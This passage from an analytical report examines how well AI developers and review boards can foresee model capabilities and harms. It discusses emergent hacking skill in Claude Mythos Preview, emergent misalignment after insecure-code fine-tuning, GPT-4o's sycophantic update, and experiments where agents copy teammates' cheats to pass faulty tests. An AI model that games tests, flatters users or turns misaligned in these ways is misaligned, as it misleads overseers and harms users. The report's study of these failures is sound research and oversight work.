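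Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed the same effect through training. They used Pythia, a set of open models with copies saved at many points in training, and took ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, but all ten models at each of the 160 million and 410 million sizes did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied between seeds. The probability a model assigned to the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

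The researchers also found that the jump happened because the model learned which earlier tokens to draw on, a choice called an attention pattern. When they copied up to 16 of these patterns from a version of the model saved just after the jump into one saved just before it, the earlier version gained most of the ability.

Neither experiment shows that frontier models acquire dangerous skills at random. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that their Pythia models all had fewer than 1 billion parameters and that the tasks were elementary. Zhao and colleagues retrained only parts of their Qwen models from random values. In both studies, the larger models succeeded more consistently. A frontier model therefore probably learns easy skills whatever the seed, and any effect of chance would be on the hardest skills a model of its size can learn. Those may well include the skills a board worries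 about, but nobody has trained enough frontier models on the same plan with different seeds to find out.

If the effect persists at large scale, the forecast in a protocol would need to be a probability, for example that eight out of ten models trained this way would learn a certain task. Several small runs at each size would help the developer estimate that probability. With only one run at each size, it would probably miss a warning such as a rise from one success in ten to four in ten.

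### Whether the word "emergence" helps

Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, object to the whole vocabulary. In their field, a property is emergent when a system reorganizes itself so that a simpler description becomes possible. Physicists can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass without following each molecule, for instance. No sudden change is required. The three researchers name five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

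- adding more of the same parts produces a new internal organization;
- the system goes through a rapid change, as when water freezes;
- the model stores information in compressed form and makes use of the compression;
- it discovers new basic elements in which to encode regularities;
- it can use abilities from one task to solve others.

A sudden rise in a test score doesn't satisfy any of these without evidence of what happened inside the model. They conclude that most of the claimed cases are better described as learning. The Pythia experiment comes closer to providing such evidence because it connects a sudden gain in ability to a change inside the model.

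Their criticism is about the concept of emergence, and it doesn't solve the forecasting problem. A skill that a model learned in an ordinary way can still surprise its developer. Emergence in the physicist's sense can even make a system easier to predict, because there are fewer variables to track. A review board can ignore the label "emergent" and look at how accurate the developer's past forecasts were.

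### Forecasts made once training has begun

Some newer methods predict abilities well, but they need a model that is already at least partly trained. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 very small models with the same design and different seeds, and tried to predict when each would acquire induction. Induction is the ability to recognize a sequence that has appeared before and continue it in the same way. It depends on a simpler component that looks back at the previous token. Howe monitored each model for this component and issued a forecast when it formed.

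Models that formed the component earlier also acquired induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would mean the two orders matched exactly). The median warning was 975 training steps, or about 15% of training. A rule based on the loss curve ranked the models equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, when the ability was already emerging. Howe then applied the forecasting rule to new models without changing it. The predicted interval contained the true moment for all 10 models with a wider design and for 9 out of 10 trained on a different artificial language.

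Howe also built a language designed to make the rule fail, in which the simple component was useful for other reasons. The rule then gave a false alarm for all ten models that could not learn induction. Combining the component with a measure of the model's behaviour removed the false alarms, but this fix required understanding how the ability works.

This forecast covers one ability in two-layer models. Howe states that its use on frontier models is not established, because researchers know what comes before induction but know of no such precursor for most dangerous abilities. Frontier developers also train one model at a time, with no comparison models deliberately prevented from learning the skill. Even if someone solved both problems, the warning would arrive midway through training, so it could help only a board that had planned a pause.

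*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a forecast made still later in a model's life. Judges compared models' recorded answers on old tests that had become too easy, and from these comparisons they could predict the abilities of models released up to a semester after those used for calibration. The method generalized well to more capable open-weight models, but it underestimated the reasoning models of early 2025, which were much better at mathematics than earlier models. Trends are least reliable when developers change how they build models, which is also when a review board would most need a forecast.

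### The jump in Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it decided not to release to the public, mainly because of the model's skill at hacking. The company's security researchers state in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) that they did not explicitly train the model to hack. The skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and the improvements that made the model better at repairing software also made it better at attacking it.

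Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the Firefox web browser, and Anthropic asked it to turn them into exploits, which are working attacks that use a program's flaws, for instance to run the attacker's own code. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an account of Mythos Preview's abilities and risks, confirms the figure for Opus 4.6 and describes Mythos Preview's test as 250 trials, which would put its success rate at about 72%.

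Almost all of those successes relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had already repaired. The test also left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences. When Anthropic removed the two flaws from the test, Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models. In all, it could use four different flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

Others tested the model too. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran both models through a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, like the one Kimi K3 faced, and reports the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report scores on ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws that university researchers assembled with help from AI companies. CyberGym, an older test, requires a model only to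 reproduce a known flaw from a description, not to build a full attack.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: share of known flaws reproduced | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox: working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181, apparently in 250 attempts |
| ExploitGym: flaws successfully exploited, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| Simulated network: average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
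| Simulated network: complete attacks, out of 10 attempts | 0 | 3 |

The partial skills improved moderately, while success at complete attacks rose from almost nothing, as one would expect from the arithmetic of p^10. In a crude model of the simulated network, every step is equally hard and one failure ends the attempt. An average of 16 steps corresponds to a success rate of about 95% per step, and an average of 22 steps to nearly 98%. The chance of completing all 32 steps would rise from about 21% to about 46%. The actual AI models did somewhat worse, completing all 32 in none and three of their ten attempts respectively, perhaps because some steps are much harder than others, though ten attempts are too few to be sure.

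The simulated network also had no active defenders, and the AI Security Institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended one. The model failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system. Even so, the improvement is hard to dispute. The research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks and concluded in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that the model was a major advance in developing exploits.

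### What could have been predicted about Mythos Preview

The direction of the change was predictable, because hacking skill tends to rise with programming skill. The AI Security Institute had been tracking models' hacking ability since 2023 and says it was already improving rapidly. No model could complete the institute's expert-level tasks before April 2025, and Mythos Preview completed 73% of them a year later.

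The pace of growth was harder to predict. Anthropic had measured how much money its models could steal, in simulation, from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The amount doubled every 1.1 months among models before Opus 4.5. Cheng and colleagues found that it doubled every 0.7 months from Opus 4.5 onwards, though the company had earlier said it expected the growth to level off eventually. Over three months, the old rate would multiply the total by about 7 and the new one by about 20, so a forecaster who correctly predicted exponential growth but assumed the old rate would have been wrong by a factor of about three. These rates are rough because the updated test contains only 12 contracts.

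Anthropic's broader measure of ability, which combines the results of many benchmarks, also began to improve faster than its earlier trend, by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3 depending on where the analysts divided the old trend from the new one. The error bars were large, partly because few tests were difficult enough for the model. Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to advances by its human researchers, and keeps the details secret. Scaling laws fitted to earlier models are least dependable when the method changes. A board might have read a description of the new method in the protocol, but it would have needed results from smaller models trained in the same way to judge its effects.

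Early signs during training that the model would have very strong general capabilities also led Anthropic to arrange a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version widely. These signs came too late for anyone approving a plan before training. They also concerned general ability and were not a forecast that successful exploits would rise from two to 181.

Outsiders had even less information. In March 2026 Anthropic said publicly that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was correct, but its employees had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February. A board that relied on published results would have judged the next training plan by a model that the company had already surpassed.

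It is harder to say how much the jump surprised Anthropic, because the published figures compare Mythos Preview with the previous model rather than with a forecast written before training. The case still supports the narrow claim that a plan can reveal what kind of skill a model will gain but not how large the gain will be. The size mattered to the decision because a model that produces an exploit twice in several hundred attempts needs different safeguards from one that does so most of the time.

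If a board had written a maximum test score into the protocol, a natural choice of test would have been Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. Anthropic ran 35 of the challenges, and Mythos Preview solved each one in all ten attempts, so the score would have shown that the model exceeded the limit but not by how much. Cheng and colleagues write that no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough for the model when Anthropic released the model to selected partners, and that two harder ones appeared over the following month. If a limit is fixed before training, someone therefore also needs the authority to replace the test when it becomes too easy for models.

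## Harms that appear only when a model is used

A developer who predicted every test score correctly could still release a harmful model, because some harms have little to do with how capable a model is. Both the plan and the early tests can miss these harms for at least four reasons. Training on one subject may change the model's behaviour on others. Some harms may appear only when many people use the model, and others only when several AI systems work together. The model people use may also differ from the one that testers assessed. Researchers and companies have documented a case of each since 2025. An ethics board could have named some of these dangers much more easily than others.

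### Bad code and bad character

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which means they trained the finished model further on a small, specialized set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the users in these examples had not asked for unsafe code and that the answers included no warning. The fine-tuned model wrote unsafe code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The team called this effect emergent misalignment.

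To narrow down the cause, the team trained two comparison models, one on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither model showed the effect, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The apparent intention behind the insecure code therefore seemed to matter, since training on code, even flawed code, was not enough to cause the effect.

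Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that the team had fixed in advance. The lower figure is fairer, because the team picked the eight questions after seeing which produced interesting behaviour. Even 6% doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary conversation, since some of the questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, give it an unusual opening to say something alarming.

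OpenAI researchers reproduced and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They generated questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Each set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers to the same questions did not. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones, which makes the problem harder to catch by reading the training data. The effect also appeared when the team showed a model no bad examples but gave higher scores to wrong answers. It was weaker under more realistic conditions, where models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive but not broadly malicious.

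The effect also varies across models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, confirmed it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both of two training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters, so the low count is weak evidence that frontier models are safe from the effect. When the researchers trained on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned. Nadaf, working with a smaller model, couldn't reproduce the difference in answers between versions trained on insecure code and versions trained on educational code. The educational versions did slightly worse. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that superficial features of the training data, such as the length of the answers, can change the outcome. The effect is well established, but its rate in one model doesn't reliably predict its rate in another.

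A well-informed ethics board could have warned that further training might weaken a model's safeguards. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2023 showing that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new data are harmless. But the board would have had much less reason to predict that training a chatbot on insecure code would lead it to express admiration for dictators. Betley's team discovered this effect by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026).

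Li and colleagues argue that the effect is nevertheless predictable. Before fine-tuning a model, they measured how similar its internal activity was when reading a test question and when reading the planned training examples. The more similar the activity, the worse the model behaved on that question after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behaviour. They calculated this from the averages of small groups of questions, so single answers are probably harder to predict. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activity recorded before fine-tuning could predict how the model would score afterwards. These methods give a developer some foresight that a written plan can't, but they require an existing model to measure, and researchers devised them only after discovering the effect by accident.

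### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users that was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial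 by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests "generally looked good". The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI's launch process did not test for. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' unease because the test results were favourable.

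The launch was complete by Friday 25 April. Staff watched the early feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday they began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. About five days passed between the first release and the end of the rollback.

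The trial users were unlikely to expose the fault, because a flattering answer is pleasant to read and any damage comes later, when someone acts on it by quitting a job or stopping a treatment. OpenAI admitted in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users' approval had also helped to train the model, so a trial that measured approval was a poor check on it.

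Small trials are also likely to miss rare harms. Suppose a model dangerously encourages a distressed person in one conversation out of 100,000. A trial of 1,000 conversations would have a 99% chance of missing this, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 cases daily. Flattery was far more common than that, since OpenAI's staff recognized it within a weekend. The calculation applies instead to the worst consequences of the flattery, which OpenAI did not count.

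A board could easily have named sycophancy as a possible harm. OpenAI had already discouraged it in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the document had an entire section on it. Staff had also discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Even without knowing this, someone reading a plan to reward popular answers might well ask what happens when people like an answer that is bad for them. Stanford's reviewers raised a similar worry about an AI tutor that learned to maximize pupils' engagement. But the first evidence that this model was sycophantic came from the expert testers, and users then confirmed it.

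### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision) in teams that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether one agent's misconduct would spread to the others. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and recorded the design and predictions of each experiment beforehand.

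Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution would fail it. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by adding a line that returned the wrong answer the test expected. This is a form of reward hacking, earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

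In some experiments, agents could open a file showing what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. These are the main results for the model that Vaid used most, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna:

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
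| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed and almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, but none on the current one | 70% |
| No teammates' work on either problem | 32% |

Small details of the set-up had large effects. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group that was not told this. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Other agents could also learn from a cheat how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass, which may be why many of them copied it even after the system had rejected it.

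Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one agent in each network that always cheated. Where honest agents posted no warnings about the faulty test, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Where they did, the share was 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of that gap may be due to some problems being more tempting to cheat on than others. The shared-file experiments are better evidence of cause, because Vaid compared agents on the same problems and changed only what they saw.

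Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the study can't show how often cheating would start and spread in a real company. Cheating to pass one faulty test is also minor, but cheating would be more serious if the agents were writing software for a bank or checking one another's safety work.

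A board could have named this danger in general terms. Researchers had published a review of the risks of interacting AI systems in 2025, and Vaid predicted from studies of human conformity that agents would copy a cheat more readily once the system had accepted it. But measuring the effect required watching agents work together. Several research teams had already done so earlier in 2026. In one of their studies, agents reported a cheat to the rest of their group but lacked the tools to stop it from spreading. Tests of gpt-5.6-luna by itself would have shown that it broke the rule 7% of the time, and its developer's training plan could hardly have listed every group of agents that customers would later put it in.

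### When the assessed model is not the final one

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack on the simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts and the attack on the industrial control system in none. Later that spring, AISI tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved at a later point in its development. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that this checkpoint completed the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial attack in three.

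With only ten attempts, two equally capable models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time in a comparison like the one on the corporate network. The first success on the industrial system is stronger evidence of a difference in capability. AISI also concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates.

In *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Logan Graham of Anthropic as saying that the newer results came from the model the company shipped when it first gave selected partners access. If so, the results do not reflect improvements made after release, and the April report described an earlier, weaker version than the one the partners already had. A board that relied on that report would have assessed an earlier model with the same name.

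A model can also do more without any change to its parameters if someone lets it work for longer. For one set of hacking tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare them over time. Six of the tasks would take a human expert at least eight hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the limit, and solved the sixth every time without it. In the simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. AISI also uses a simple scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of its work, and says a better one would raise the scores.

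None of this should surprise a board. In 2023, policy researchers had listed new tools and further training as sources of extra capability, and AISI wrote in its April report that it expected better results with more computing power. But a board could not have learned the size of the gain from the plan, and AISI discovered it by testing again. A board could at least approve a particular version of a model, tested with a stated set of tools and a stated amount of computing power, and require a new assessment when any of these changes. It would then have to decide how large a change must be to require one. OpenAI concluded from the flattery episode that no launch is small. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, with many small adjustments in each.

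### Failures to look

A sceptic could say that none of these cases reveals a limit of foresight, because in each one somebody failed to run an obvious test. This is mostly right for the flattering update. Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company "hadn't run the right tests". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* likewise treats the missing tests as a sign that OpenAI released the update too early. Willison (2025) considers the biggest mistake to be letting automated tests and user trials overrule the experts' impressions. A board could have prevented that mistake by requiring a sycophancy test and settling in advance who would make the final decision if the testers' impressions conflicted with the statistics. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block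 a launch, even when user trials look good.

It is still unclear what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one, a question Adler himself raised. The testers' unease also looks more decisive in hindsight. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, notes that odd behaviour is common in new models and that it can be very hard to say exactly what is wrong. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers felt uneasy about models that turned out to be fine, so nobody can tell how many good updates a company would hold back if it always deferred to its testers.

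The sceptic's case also supports advance approval less than it might seem to. If OpenAI failed because it did not look for the problem, the remedy is a sycophancy test. That test requires a trained model and someone to act on the result, so a single approval at the start would still not be enough.

Schreiber and Goldstein similarly argue that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. They saved copies of their models during fine-tuning and found that most had learned to write insecure code before they began to misbehave on other subjects. In five of the seven training runs that went wrong, stopping early would have avoided the problem while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. With medical advice, however, no model could keep that much of the skill without becoming misaligned. Stopping early also requires developers to test repeatedly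 during training for bad behaviour on subjects far from the training data. That is reasonable advice today, but before 2025 hardly anyone would have thought to test a coding model on unrelated subjects such as its views on dictators.

Even developers who know about the effect can run the standard tests and miss it. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, as might happen if some bad examples slipped into a large training set. When a fifth of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 22.3%. In another experiment, they trained the model on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. It behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers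 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Attempts to repair a model can hide the problem in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to make a misaligned model behave well on their test questions. Dubiński and colleagues gave their models up to 10,000 such examples, and some still misbehaved when a question resembled the insecure code. They also found misalignment in models trained on the educational version of the insecure code, which the original study had found did not cause misalignment.

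The researchers knew which cues to try because they had planted the bad examples themselves. A frontier developer, with a vast training set and no list of its faults, would have to guess. Its testers could not fairly be accused of failing to look, because they would have looked where everyone agreed they should and found nothing. It is less clear how often this happens outside the laboratory. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports the criticism that training on narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for a model's full training. The mixed training sets partly answer this criticism, but Dubiński and colleagues describe their own experiments as small and artificial.

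The sceptic is right that developers could test teams of agents much more thoroughly than they do. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see one another's marked work, which a developer could arrange before release. But such a test would cover only the teams the developer thought to build. Customers will write their own instructions, and in Vaid's experiments a single sentence about how the system accepts work raised cheating from 6% to 44%.

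## Continuing review: renewals, incident reports and monitoring

Customers will always use models in ways that no developer tested, so review has to continue after the first approval. Medical research has long experience with this kind of review.

### Yearly renewal

Under the US rules, a board must review an approved study again at intervals that match its risk, and at least once a year. Researchers typically report how many people have joined, who dropped out, what went wrong, and whether new findings elsewhere change the balance of risk and benefit. The board then applies the same criteria it used in the first review.

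The revised Common Rule, which most institutions had to follow from January 2019, no longer requires yearly review for most minimal-risk studies (those no riskier than daily life or a routine medical check) or for studies that have only data analysis left. A board can still insist on renewal in these cases, but it has to record why.

Much AI research no longer needs yearly renewal. The University of Washington divides the development of a medical AI system into discovery, translation (testing and validation) and deployment. Studies in the first two stages usually qualify for expedited review, the quicker procedure for low-risk research, and the revised rule exempts such studies from renewal. Unless the board asks for further review, it may not see a model again while the researchers are building it.

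Audits from before the change found that renewal reviews were poor. The US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in *Scientific Research* (1996) that some boards had so many studies that they could spend only a minute or two on each. The health department's inspector general concluded in *Institutional Review Boards* (1998) that boards did very little continuing review of the research they had approved. They relied mostly on the researchers' own paperwork. A member can check in two minutes that a form is complete, but not whether the researcher has understood what the bad results mean.

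These audits are old, and they measured effort rather than results. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found 43 studies of American boards, which covered delays and inconsistent decisions much more than whether the boards made anyone safer. There is good evidence that renewal was often perfunctory, but very little about what careful renewal would achieve.

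### Incident reports and interim results

If something goes badly wrong, researchers can't wait for the yearly renewal to report it. The US rules require prompt reports of "unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects or others". Under the health department's guidance, an event qualifies if it is unexpected in its nature, severity or frequency, is at least possibly related to the research, and suggests a greater risk of harm than was previously known. The guidance recommends telling the board about serious medical events within a week and about other qualifying events within two weeks.

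A problem can be reportable even if nobody was hurt. If a thief steals a laptop with participants' unprotected medical records, the researcher should report it even if the thief never opens the files. The duty also covers risks to "others", so it is wider than the approval criteria, which concern risks to research subjects. A board could therefore learn of a danger to people outside the study that it had no reason to consider when it approved the project.

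The test of unexpectedness is hard to apply to AI. OpenAI had named sycophancy as a fault to avoid long before it released the GPT-4o update that flattered users, so it could have argued that the problem was anticipated. A board could answer that argument only if it had a forecast of how often the model would flatter people, because a higher rate would then count as unexpected. This is another reason to have developers write down their predictions.

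In a large drug trial, a data monitoring committee independent of the researchers compares the patients getting the drug with those who aren't at set times, and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The committee knows which patients are in each group, which the researchers and the ethics board usually don't know during the trial.

Checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive. If a committee applies the usual 5% significance test at each of five checks, a drug with no effect has about a 14% chance of appearing to differ from the placebo at least once. Committees therefore often require much stronger evidence at early checks than at the end, though they may accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit.

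The obvious comparison group for an AI model is the users who still have the previous version. A monitoring committee for OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o would have seen the same favourable figures as the company, unless someone had decided beforehand to measure something other than approval, such as how often the model endorsed a dangerous plan.

### The fialuridine trial

In 1993 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, was testing fialuridine (FIAU) against chronic hepatitis B. The only approved treatment worked in 25% to 40% of patients, and FIAU had looked highly effective in early tests, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). Thirteen weeks into the planned six months, one patient suddenly went into hospital with liver failure. The researchers immediately halted the trial and told everyone to stop taking the drug, but six more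 patients became gravely ill.

The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995) reports that seven of the trial's 15 outpatients suffered severe toxicity. Five of the seven died, and liver transplants probably saved the other two. The drug had been damaging mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. By the time the first patient's liver failed, the other patients had already suffered this damage, so faster reporting of that first case could hardly have helped them.

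Signs had appeared in an earlier trial. One man took FIAU for 28 days in March and April 1992 and noticed numbness and tingling only in late September, five months after his last dose. The Institute of Medicine also describes a patient from that trial who came to the NIH in October 1992 with fatigue, nausea and numb feet. After an ultrasound and a CT scan, his doctors concluded that he was having a flare of hepatitis in response to the drug. That was a reasonable guess, since a flare during treatment can mean that the immune system has begun to attack the virus. The poisoning therefore looked like the disease, or even like a sign that the treatment was working.

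A doctor can judge every case sensibly and still miss a pattern. Suppose 200 patients take a drug, 20 would have got worse anyway, and the drug makes another ten worse in the same way. For each of the 30 who get worse, the disease is the more likely cause, by two to one, so a doctor who considers them one at a time will blame the disease every time. Someone who adds them up will see 30 cases where 20 were expected, and a count that high would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

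After the disaster, investigators added up the cases from the earlier trials. They found at least five other deaths and five hospitalizations that FIAU might have caused, according to Discover's *The Cure that Killed*.

The official inquiries disagreed about blame. BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994) reports that an NIH panel decided the deaths came from a new form of delayed toxicity and were "an unavoidable accident". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had formally warned the investigators and the companies that they had broken reporting and protocol rules, and that following them could have led to more caution. Public Citizen, a consumer group, alleged that the drug company Eli Lilly did not report a healthy volunteer's hospitalization with liver toxicity until 27 July 1993, a month after the trial stopped. That case would have been unusually informative because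 the volunteer had no hepatitis that could explain the toxicity. Public Citizen argued that a report within the legal limit of ten days would probably have saved at least three lives, though this assumes that the FDA would have recognized the danger and acted quickly.

The FDA proposed that companies send it cumulative reports of serious reactions and deaths every six months. The Institute of Medicine opposed this because, according to The Pharma Letter, it feared the reports would seriously delay drugs for life-threatening diseases, in which patients often get worse because of the illness itself. But those are also the diseases in which doctors find it hardest to spot a drug's effect case by case. Cumulative reports can delay drugs, but the FIAU case is a strong argument for requiring them, at least while a drug is new.

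The same mistake is easy to make with a chatbot. If a user in a mental health crisis comes to harm after months of conversation, the people who handle the case can reasonably attribute the harm to the illness. Showing that the chatbot makes things worse would require comparing the number of such cases with the number expected among similar people who don't use it. No single hospital, court or customer has a full count of the cases, and the developer has only part of it.

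### Approving later changes in advance

Medical device regulators have had to deal with software that changes after approval. Normally a company that significantly changes an approved device has to apply again. At the end of 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve predetermined change control plans, which set out the changes a company may make without a new application.

In its guidance on AI devices, the FDA asks companies for three documents. The first describes the planned changes. The second explains how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and deliver the update, and what results the new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. For example, a plan for software that detects strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners as long as the software still finds 90% of strokes. If the original approval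 covered only adults, the company would have to apply again to extend the software's use to children.

A frontier developer could write a similar change control plan for its routine updates, with maximum scores on tests of dangerous skills. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have needed a new application under almost any such plan, since its score on Moonshot's hacking test was more than twice that of K3. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o might well have been allowed, because each of its changes looked routine and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Change control plans work best when a device has a single purpose and everyone agrees on what counts as failure. Frontier models have many uses and no agreed definition of failure, so a plan could cover only the failures that someone had thought to measure.

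Universities have also begun to ask about models that change. The University of Washington's guidance, in force since August 2025, covers research led by its medical school that recruits the university's patients or uses their data. Researchers must submit a new application or a modification for each further stage of a system's development. The review board also checks whether the study has enough monitoring and feedback to catch unexpected behaviour. Consent forms should tell participants whether the system is fixed or keeps learning, and that its outputs may change. Researchers should consider whether a change might affect someone's willingness to stay in the study. If so, they may need to ask for consent again.

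Emory University's review board asks on its form whether a model keeps learning while researchers evaluate it. *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research* (Huang, 2026), a set of slides that gives one reviewer's view and not official policy, advises researchers to say exactly what will change. New instructions or tools differ from further training, and both differ from continuous learning. The sample application avoids the problem by locking the model version, its parameters and its prompt before the analysis starts. Any later project goes in as a new submission or an amendment.

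Locking the model is good advice for a team that runs it on its own server. Researchers who use a commercial chatbot may not control when the supplier updates it, and may not know when it has changed. They can record the version and date and repeat a fixed set of test questions during the study to check for changes, but the board that approved the study has no authority over the supplier.

### Periodic reports from AI companies

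In 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. The company now regularly publishes Risk Reports on the safety of its models as a group. If it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must also publicly explain how the new model changes the analysis.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to go through this process. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, but was less confident than for any earlier model that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for automated research. Anthropic defines that threshold as AI compressing two years of progress into one. It published this assessment in April, six weeks after its staff began using an early version. According to the system card, the policy's duty to publish an update begins with a release, so the first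 weeks of internal use did not trigger it.

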